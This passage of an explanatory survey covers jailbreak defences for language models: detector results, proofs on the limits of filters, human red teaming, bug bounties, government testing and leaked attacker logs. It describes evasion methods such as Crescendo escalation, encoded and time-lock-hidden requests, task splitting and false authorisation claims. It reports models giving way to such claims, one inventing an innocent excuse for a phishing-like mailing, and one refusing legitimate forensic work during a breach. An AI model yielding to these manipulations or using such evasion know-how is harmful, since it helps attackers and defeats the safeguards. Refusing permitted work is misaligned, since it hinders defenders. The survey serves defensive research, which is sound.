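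Scoring each message separately worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUC of 0.81. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught about half of the attacks. Scoring longer groups of messages together worked less well, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, every setting was close to guessing. Scoring the entire history at once was slightly better than the rest, so the best setting for one model may not suit another.

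GradSafe failed to detect Crescendo. On 149 successful attacks, its AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, where attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary conversations. In Crescendo, the target model writes most of the harmful text, but GradSafe scores only the user's messages. Llama Guard 3, a widely used text classifier, did even worse when the researchers gave it only the user's side. It can also classify replies, so this did not test its normal use. The result still shows that a detector for Crescendo needs both sides of the conversation.

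*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) uses both sides of the conversation. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its content and treats the conversation as a path through the resulting space. Its classifier uses features such as the path's length and directness. On 7,525 Crescendo attacks, it distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99.

Nearly all of that came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of longer conversations, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, the AUC was 0.61.

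The early signal is weak and comes from a biased sample. By the paper's figures, the six-turn test includes only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks, because the others finished sooner. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the study did not test whether the classifier can distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. Defenders need that comparison most, and the base-rate problem would make a detector with an AUC of 0.70 useless on its own.

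### Attackers who adapt, and the defenders' reply

Researchers tested most of these defences only against attacks that predate them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around THRD's prompts or scoring could weaken it, but they did not test one. Sheta and colleagues make no claim about attackers who target the gradient score.

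The evidence for Anthropic's filters is stronger because they have been tested against people trying to beat them. The automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests got past them, and expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken, as long as it makes attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Combining several layers of safeguards helps. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. Real layers share some weaknesses, particularly when their developers train them on the same examples, so the true figure would be higher. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend separate input and output filters, and monitoring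 the model's reasoning and internal signals.

Monitoring and patching can help after an attack has succeeded. Anthropic analyses usage for patterns of misuse and keeps Fable prompts and outputs for 30 days. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have stopped it from discussing. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also found that weaker public models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker would have gained little.

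The patch's new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a provider can patch only the attacks it learns about. Anthropic concedes that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims instead to make successful jailbreaks hard to find and to limit what they unlock.

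## Mathematical limits on filters and safety training

Testing can show which attacks a safeguard stopped, but not whether a better safeguard could stop them all. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. The practical importance of each proof depends on how well its assumptions fit real systems.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training usually makes harmful answers rare rather than impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions this is not enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

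P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. In the cooking assistant, P₋ might favour text typical of a chef who gives away recipes, and P₊ text typical of one who never does. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

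Wolf and colleagues assume that α is greater than zero and that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two parts are easy to tell apart. Each new sentence from P₋ must add, on average, more than β to the logarithm of the odds that P₋ wrote the text. They then prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

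sentences can push the whole model's average score below γ + ε, however small ε is.

In the proof, the attacker fills the prompt with sentences drawn from P₋. The model bases its next words on the text so far, so by Bayes' rule each of these sentences shifts weight from P₊ to P₋. The odds of P₋ start at about α and reach about α × e^(βn) after n sentences. Once the odds are high enough, the model's continuation resembles text drawn from P₋.

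The formula depends on α only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour much rarer gives little extra protection. If β is 2 and ε is 0.1, the attacker needs about nine sentences when α is one in a million and about twelve when it is one in a billion.

An attacker can also bring out the bad behaviour over a conversation, but has to write more, because each well-behaved reply shifts weight back to P₊. The extra text needed to offset these replies grows with their length. A refusal therefore makes later refusals more likely, which fits the finding that Crescendo did worse on some tasks when the attacker could not delete refused messages. The theorem does not explain why escalation would work better than a single prompt, because it assumes that the early replies work against the attacker, whereas Crescendo is designed to draw out replies that help.

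Nobody can separate the two parts of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an unwanted trait and used it in place of P₋. About three sentences from the copy were enough to change the original model's behaviour, which was close to the predicted number. A protective system instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as large after safety training as before it. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

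The least certain assumption is that dangerous behaviour separates this cleanly from the rest. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that every bad sentence adds about the same amount of evidence. Anil and colleagues' many-shot results instead followed a power law, with each extra example helping less than the last. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds under a weaker assumption, in which the evidence per sentence shrinks in a similar way.

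The theorem also describes a model with no filter around it. The prompt in the proof consists of openly bad sentences, which an input filter might well catch. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of language-model theory, still lists the theorem's central conclusion among the hard limits on alignment: training that only weakens bad behaviour cannot guarantee safety against jailbreaks.

### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

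An output filter might catch what safety training misses. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can guarantee this by judging each output on its own, because an attacker can assemble a forbidden text from permitted ones. They call this a mosaic attack and write the forbidden text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the e's are the permitted parts and S is the structure that combines them.

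Suppose the secret house sauce is mayonnaise with smoked chillies and pickled lemon. A user asks the cooking assistant how to make mayonnaise, smoke chillies and pickle lemons, each in a separate conversation, then mixes the results. No single reply reveals the secret, and a filter that blocked any of them would block ordinary cooking advice. Monitoring whole conversations would not help either, because each contains only one question.

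This attacker must already know which three things to ask for, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge often makes the attack impractical. Similarly, someone could spell out any secret using letters from a model's output, but only if they already knew the secret.

In their most extreme case, the attacker needs no such knowledge. They assume that the model can convert text into binary digits without mistakes and that no input filter stops the request. If the output filter permits even two replies, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The attacker then asks for one digit per conversation until the text is complete. A filter that judges each output separately can therefore guarantee secrecy only if it permits just one reply.

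At eight digits per character and one digit per conversation, a 500-character recipe would take 4,000 conversations. The proof requires only that this is possible, but an operator who limits or monitors accounts could easily notice it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring.

They also prove that a filter on replies must permit everything or nothing if it has no information about which codes the reader can decode. They reason that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version should be forbidden to any reader who can decode it. But for any permitted text, some code would turn a forbidden text into it.

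This standard is very strict. A code that turned the sauce recipe into an ordinary pancake recipe would generally have to be designed for those two texts, so the attacker would already need to know the secret. Attackers usually rely on general-purpose codes, which often produce odd-looking text that a filter can block. The proof also does not cover filters that check the request and the reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, or filters that use the model's internal representations.

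### Filters weaker than the model

Operators want filters to be cheap, so most filters use far less computing power than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can exploit this difference. Their theorem on input filters has four main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model takes t steps and the filter t^ε, with ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a model that took a million steps would have a filter that took a thousand.
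- The filter's designers can query the model, but the filter has no access to its weights.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let most of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of work.

Under these assumptions, there is a model for which an attacker can quickly write harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from harmless ones.

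The standard time-lock puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. A solver has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, let n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 2 and t = 1,000. The solver has to do 1,000 squarings. The creator first finds the remainder when 2^1000 is divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, which is 16. The creator then finds the remainder when 2^16 is divided by 35, which takes four squarings and is also 16. Real puzzles use numbers far too large for anyone to find the primes.

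The proof then has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. The attacker uses them in place of the random choices that a text generator makes between words, so the result reads like an ordinary message, perhaps a question about pancakes.
3. The filter lets the message through. To tell it from a real question about pancakes, the filter would have to tell the puzzle from random digits, which by assumption takes longer than it has.
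4. The model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The last step is open to objection because the researchers designed their model to behave this way, and no ordinary chatbot does. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter built without access to a model's internals should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a filter sold as safe for every model, but it is less of a problem for a company that builds a filter only for its own model.

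Real models can still decode some prompts that their filters cannot. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots by using a simple letter-substitution code that the models could decode. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* described encrypted instructions that got past guardrails because the guardrails scanned the text without decrypting it.

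The 2026 version of Ball and colleagues' paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, adds a small test of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 66% to 88% when encoded, depending on the encoding. These figures measure only how often prompts got past the filter, and the paper gives just two examples of a model then answering one, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

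A second theorem covers output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. It assumes that the filter doesn't have enough time to detect the harm in a reply, for instance because the user must solve a time-lock puzzle to read it. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, as it may be when the model answers a disguised request in plain language.

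They conclude that filters need about as much computing power as the model and access to its internals. The conclusion about computing power goes further than the theorem, which shows that much weaker filters can fail but not how much power would be enough for a particular model. Access to the internals may also reduce the computing power a filter needs. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system, for instance, can use the model's own decoding work. The theorem does not cover such probes, but that does not mean they would catch every hidden request.

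### Imperfect filters can still be useful

Newer theorems also depend heavily on the kind of defence they describe. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, make every unsafe prompt safe, and be continuous. Continuous means that a tiny change in the prompt causes only a tiny change in the rewritten version. If a continuous program leaves safe prompts unchanged right up to the border with unsafe ones, it must also leave prompts on the border unchanged, and it can barely alter unsafe prompts just beyond the border.

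This theorem does not apply to most of the filters discussed so far, because they switch abruptly from allowing to blocking at a threshold. It also does not cover output filters, combinations of defences or human review. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a related proof that models which represent instructions and data in the same way cannot have a worst-case guarantee against prompt injection. It suggests a different model architecture instead.

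Researchers who build defences often accept such limits. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model's internal states away from harmful regions, offers no worst-case guarantee, because the training examples are finite and the range of possible text is enormous. It argues that learned safeguards can still be useful in deployed systems.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program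 will do.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them very rarely in practice. For any pattern of ordinary use, a finite list of outputs covers almost everything the model will produce. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden one through and seldom blocks a permitted one. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. Such a filter isn't a practical design, because no single algorithm could correctly separate permitted from forbidden outputs on every such list if the policy is undecidable.

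A low average error rate does not protect against someone who looks for the errors. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at no less than

a × s × L,

where a is the share of uses that come from attackers, s is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and L is the smallest loss that such an output causes. Suppose that a better filter reduces s from 50% to 0.1%. Neither filter is perfect, but the minimum expected loss falls by a factor of 500. If attempts are independent, the average number an attacker needs rises from 2 to 1,000, which gives the operator many more chances to notice.

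The theorems do not give the value of s for a real system. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attack takes little effort and nearly always works, but only on a model designed for it. Wolf and colleagues calculate how long a successful prompt has to be, but not how much effort it takes to find one. Testers have to measure that effort, which varied widely between models in FAR.AI's random search.

Amer and colleagues therefore advise policymakers against requiring that a system never produce content defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and attacker. An absolute rule is more realistic for AI agents' actions. No filter can determine from the text of every possible program whether it will email the sauce recipe to a stranger, but a monitor can block every attempt to send email if it observes every action and can stop it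 in time.

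## Human red teaming and government testing

How much effort a jailbreak takes depends on who is looking for it, so developers and governments pay skilled people to look. An automated attack can do only what its designers built into it, whereas a person may recognise that a filter, not the model, blocked a message, or may drop a technique that isn't working and invent another. Experience also helps people choose among known techniques, as it did for the red-teamer who designed FAR.AI's expert variants.

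Human testing comes in four main formats.

| Format | Testers | Typical access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | A small, trained team | A chat window | High cost, so few targets and requests |
| Public competitions | Anyone who signs up | A chat window or test site | Uneven skill |
| Bug bounties | Outsiders who earn money for each weakness they report | A product or trial system | Failure pays nothing, so people may give up on hard targets |
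| Government testing | Specialists at public bodies | Sometimes prototypes and internal tools | Depends on developers' cooperation |

### Scale AI's human jailbreaks

The best-known study of contracted experts is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the data company Scale AI. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defences built on the small model Llama-3-8B. They used an ordinary chat window, so they could not prefill an answer or edit the model's earlier replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started over, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another tester could try. GPT-4o made the final check.

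The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests against CYGNET, a closed defence whose developers had reported 0% success for every earlier attack. On the three open defences, Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The human testers still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers did, but the human testers broke it more often.

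These results don't isolate the value of human skill. Only the people could attack over several turns, and about 92% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one. The people were also limited by time and the software by steps, and these limits aren't equivalent. Li and colleagues therefore warn against a one-to-one comparison. They left out Crescendo, the obvious automated method to compare, because its code was not yet available. Bullwinkel and colleagues later succeeded with an automated Crescendo against circuit breakers, which suggests that much of the human advantage came from having several turns, though they tested only ten tasks.

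Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and the defences that people broke less often did not take longer to break. The 30-minute limit may partly explain this, because a jailbreak that would have taken an hour counts as a failure and is left out of the average.

Li and colleagues' testers had more trouble with specialised knowledge. They tried to recover answers to 43 questions from a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to erase dangerous knowledge of biology. Most could not do this in half an hour, so the researchers removed the half-hour limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, but lower than against any of the other defences. None had technical experience in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker would need it.

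Scale AI published 537 of the conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. The published set can't be used to calculate a success rate because it includes only successful attacks and the company removed sensitive conversations. Other researchers now use the set for testing, as Sheta and colleagues did with the detector GradSafe. Their test measures whether GradSafe detects the attacks, not whether the attacks still work on current models.

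The success rates are out of date, since all four defences protected a small model from 2024. The nearest recent equivalent is AMT-X, which Shen and colleagues used to jailbreak much newer models, but the attacks were automated and the models had no added filters.

### A student red-teaming challenge

Competitions produce far more attempts than contracted experts can. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, collected about 600,000 adversarial prompts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller challenge, but one in which the researchers labelled every conversation by the techniques in it. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Their tasks included getting it to show bias, give harmful information or reveal a hidden word. They succeeded in 185 of 1,364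 conversations (13.6%).

| Family of techniques | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strings computed in earlier research | 51 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning (gradual escalation, many examples, planted falsehoods) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload (distractions, split-up requests) | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
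| Claimed privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Data poisoning, which here means corrupting the conversation rather than the training data, worked best among the techniques that students wrote themselves, but its lead over impersonation is small enough to be chance. Encodings may have worked poorly because small models often can't decode them, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

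Most conversations combined several techniques. A conversation counts towards every family it used, so the rows add up to far more than 1,364, and a technique's high success rate may be due to another technique often used with it. By a rough calculation from the totals, conversations that used any technique drew on about 1.9 families on average, and the successful ones on about 1.8. These averages don't suggest that adding more families made an attack stronger, although students may have tried more of them on the harder tasks.

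One task distorted the comparison between techniques. The students had to make the model break an arbitrary restriction in its system instructions, and they succeeded 48% of the time. The weakness of such rules compared with trained refusal can't fully explain this rate, because the tasks about hidden text relied on them too. Techniques that students used often on this task look more effective than they are. If every technique worked 48% of the time on this task and 10% of the time on the others, a technique with half its attempts on this task would score 29%, and one with none would score 10%.

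Giarrusso and colleagues therefore also compared combinations without the easy task. The most successful was then DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known public persona prompt that adds conflicting instructions to a fictional setting. It worked in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), but with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 53%.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 of the successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 66% of these attempts, and 78% when its instructions described the techniques. The test included no harmless conversations, so it could not show whether the descriptions also increased false alarms.

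### Bug bounties

Anthropic has run several bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers. In the first, reported by Sharma and colleagues, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype was unusually hard to jailbreak because it also blocked a large share of harmless requests.

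In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of a later round, which tested the probe and classifier that protect Claude Sonnet 4.5.

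The newer filters, with one universal jailbreak found in 3,700 hours, may be no weaker than the prototype, with none found in 3,000. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. The totals also don't show how long a good attacker would need, because they count beginners' and experts' hours equally. Participation is voluntary, and someone who could make more money from a jailbreak than the bounty pays has little reason to report it.

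Bounty programmes can also reuse the jailbreaks people submit. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models in turn. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 partway through. As with any fixed set of attacks, the decline is weaker evidence of how well the models resist new ones.

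Counting jailbreaks also gives a trivial one the same weight as a dangerous one. Soon after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, an outsider announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. By contrast, a technique that Amazon researchers reported that month prompted US export controls on the model, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. When Anthropic restored access in July, it also published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it had worked on with partners.

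### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must work across a range of malicious requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

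The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

The factor of 40 arises partly because the expert used an already public weakness on the first system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. A novice would probably need far longer to develop such an attack, but could use a published one in minutes. The seven hours therefore protect a system only if nobody shares the attack or the provider patches it quickly.

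Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and protection is uneven. In a talk, Davies put the time at about 5 hours for biology but around 10 minutes for some other harmful requests. Across providers, it ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. UK AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort companies put into defences, rather than to how capable their models are. In a public competition on AI agents that UK AISI worked on with the security company Gray Swan, models' GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack.

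Later tests concentrated on hacking. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours in spring 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. That is close to the 2025 figure for biology, which suggests that at least one provider had extended strong safeguards to hacking, but not that the time experts need to find a jailbreak is still growing by large multiples.

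The institute also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. The security company Penligent reports this from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. The jailbreaks worked in long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

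FAR.AI's 1,500 static variants, by contrast, produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, even for hacking. The two results are compatible because the institute's experts could adapt to the model's responses and tested versions that OpenAI had not finished patching. Their test is closer to what a determined attacker could do, while FAR.AI's is easier to repeat on other models.

### Results from the newest models

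OpenAI reports that its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training, so the figures probably describe the model's own refusals and not the whole system with its filters. That would help explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could refuse so few of these requests and still do well in FAR.AI's test, where the filters were on.

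OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer interactions. The company ran regression tests with jailbreaks from earlier rounds and tried new automated attacks, in addition to internal and external testing.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks, and it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because it isn't a success rate. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable would give any user abilities that Anthropic means to reserve for organisations it has approved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards for hacking and biology, while Anthropic gives Mythos only to the approved organisations.

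The best comparisons for Google's models come from outside tests. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's against FAR.AI's static attacks and in Gray Swan's newer averages for chemical weapons.

### Unequal access and untried attacks

Government testers can find weaknesses that outsiders would probably miss, because developers give them more access. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off selected defences for them. With one defence off, a tester can find out what gets past the next, then combine the techniques that work against each. An ordinary attacker would have to learn the same things from refusals alone, and might be banned first. The time experts take with this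 help may therefore understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

Even testers with privileged access depend on the developer's timetable. After UK AISI reported its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Independent researchers have even less access. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give them effective channels for reporting jailbreaks before and after a model's release. Without such channels, a developer may never learn about a weakness that an outsider has found.

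Testing cannot cover attacks that nobody has tried. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Guided only by the system's responses, the attacker searches for prefixes that get a request past the filter. Zhu and colleagues ran the search once against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 prefixes. On three Claude models, these got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter. Earlier red-teamers had found very few serious jailbreaks in thousands of hours. Anthropic could still catch such an attacker by monitoring accounts, because the search requires a great many queries.

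## Evidence from real attackers and deployed products

Expert testers show how a determined attacker could break a system, but real attackers often have easier options, such as lying about why they are asking or switching to another model. Evidence of what they do comes mainly from records that attackers left exposed, tests of deployed products, and incidents that companies chose to report.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

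Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a log of users' prompts on their computers. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this* described what Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, had found in attackers' logs. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos doesn't give the total number of logs or the share of requests that models refused, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

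Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encodings. The table lists the methods that worked, with harmless equivalents.

| Method | What attackers did | Equivalent for the cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership claim | Said that the target computers were theirs | Claiming to own the restaurant chain |
| Exercise label | Described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty | Saying that the recipe is for a staff quiz |
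| Task splitting | Spread risky steps over several sessions and files | Asking for one ingredient per session |
| Standing permission | Saved a note in the model's memory approving all later work | Saving a note that the user may see every recipe |
| Neutral wording | Replaced openly malicious verbs with ordinary ones | Asking the assistant to "catalogue" the sauce |

None of these methods requires knowledge of how language models work. The false claims fit AML.T0054 reasonably well, since MITRE's example of a persona is a security researcher. Task splitting is a practical version of the mosaic attack, in which an attacker combines permitted parts into something forbidden.

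The most elaborate example of task splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems without human help. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, following 15 numbered playbooks. No agent had the full objective, so no single task looked like a complete attack. The operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused anything. Oasis Security had analysed the toolkit earlier, according to *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026).

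A filter that examines one conversation at a time has little to flag in such a campaign. A provider that monitors whole accounts could link the conversations, but Axios reports that some attackers seemed to be using companies' stolen accounts and access tokens. Banning a stolen account harms its owner and does little to stop the attacker.

### Refusals that came late or gave way

Models sometimes refused. One attacker with little programming skill asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test protection for a home network, and the model built it. The attacker later mentioned Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which seemed to be under the attacker's control. The model became increasingly unwilling to help, but the attacker already had the basic tool. The early turns in this conversation gave the model more reason to refuse, whereas in Crescendo they make a later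 refusal less likely.

In another case, a model described a mass-mailing plan as close to phishing but withdrew its objection after the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own service. The names of the mailing lists suggested that the addresses had come from other companies, but the model invented an innocent explanation for the names.

A third set of 64 sessions came from a Portuguese-speaking security tester whose work may have been partly legitimate. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a form for stealing login details. In other sessions, it helped with attacks after only a short claim to own the site or server. It also ran a password-guessing program that made about 1.9 million attempts without finding a working login. A judge that scored only compliance would still count that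 as a success.

The cases Talos describes are more mixed than its conclusion that guardrails gave little protection on any platform. Models frequently asked inexperienced users for proof of authorisation, and one agreed to check for weaknesses but not to change anything on the target's systems. Such refusals slowed attackers, although they could sometimes overcome them by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

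It is also hard to tell which claims of permission were false. One user's files listed the permitted targets, excluded methods and payment rates of a real bug bounty programme, and Talos judged that the user was a legitimate researcher. If such a claim is true, the model's help is not a jailbreak. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living. Refusing everyone would also hinder defenders. During a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*.

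### How far the logs can be trusted

The logs are valuable because the attackers were pursuing their own goals and did not expect researchers to read their prompts. But Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their files, and more careful attackers may or may not use more sophisticated methods. The cases probably also overrepresent successful attacks, since someone who gave up after two refusals would leave little to report.

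Some cases are evidence of AI use but not of jailbreaking. A French-speaking operator scanned 9,180 internet hosts for a known software flaw and collected data from 54 targets. Talos recovered the operator's standing instructions to the AI but no conversations, so it could not tell whether the model ever refused. In a cryptocurrency-mining operation, the recovered conversations did not connect the AI to the mining software.

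A separate set of logs supports the main finding. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports an analysis by OpenAnalysis of an attacker who repeatedly described an intrusion as an authorised red-team exercise. The attacker worded the request for each stage as professional security testing, and once the agent had accepted the premise, it could continue through several stages.

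A Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, according to *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026). If the jailbreak is built into the tool, one working method could serve many customers, who would not have to jailbreak a model themselves.

### Tests of consumer products

Product tests can give success rates, which the logs cannot. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports results as of November 2024 for 17 chatbots and writing tools. All 17 were vulnerable to some form of jailbreak, although Unit 42 had expected the products to be safer than the models inside them because companies can add their own filters.

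The testers entered prompts by hand on the products' ordinary web pages. They used six single-turn strategies and two multi-turn ones, with five prompts for each strategy, and sent every prompt five times. This made 2,550 single-turn and 850 multi-turn attempts across the products for each of eight goals. Five goals involved harmful content, such as malware, and the other three involved leaks of system instructions, training data or personal information.

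For harmful content, the single-turn strategies succeeded 20.7% to 28.3% of the time, depending on the goal, and the multi-turn ones 39.5% to 54.6%. Unit 42 concludes that multi-turn strategies are generally more effective, but warns that it chose the two strongest multi-turn strategies and a much wider range of single-turn ones. The results for malware show how much this matters:

| Strategy | Success rate for malware |
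|---|---|
| Storytelling (single-turn) | 73.9% |
| Bad Likert Judge (multi-turn) | 56.7% |
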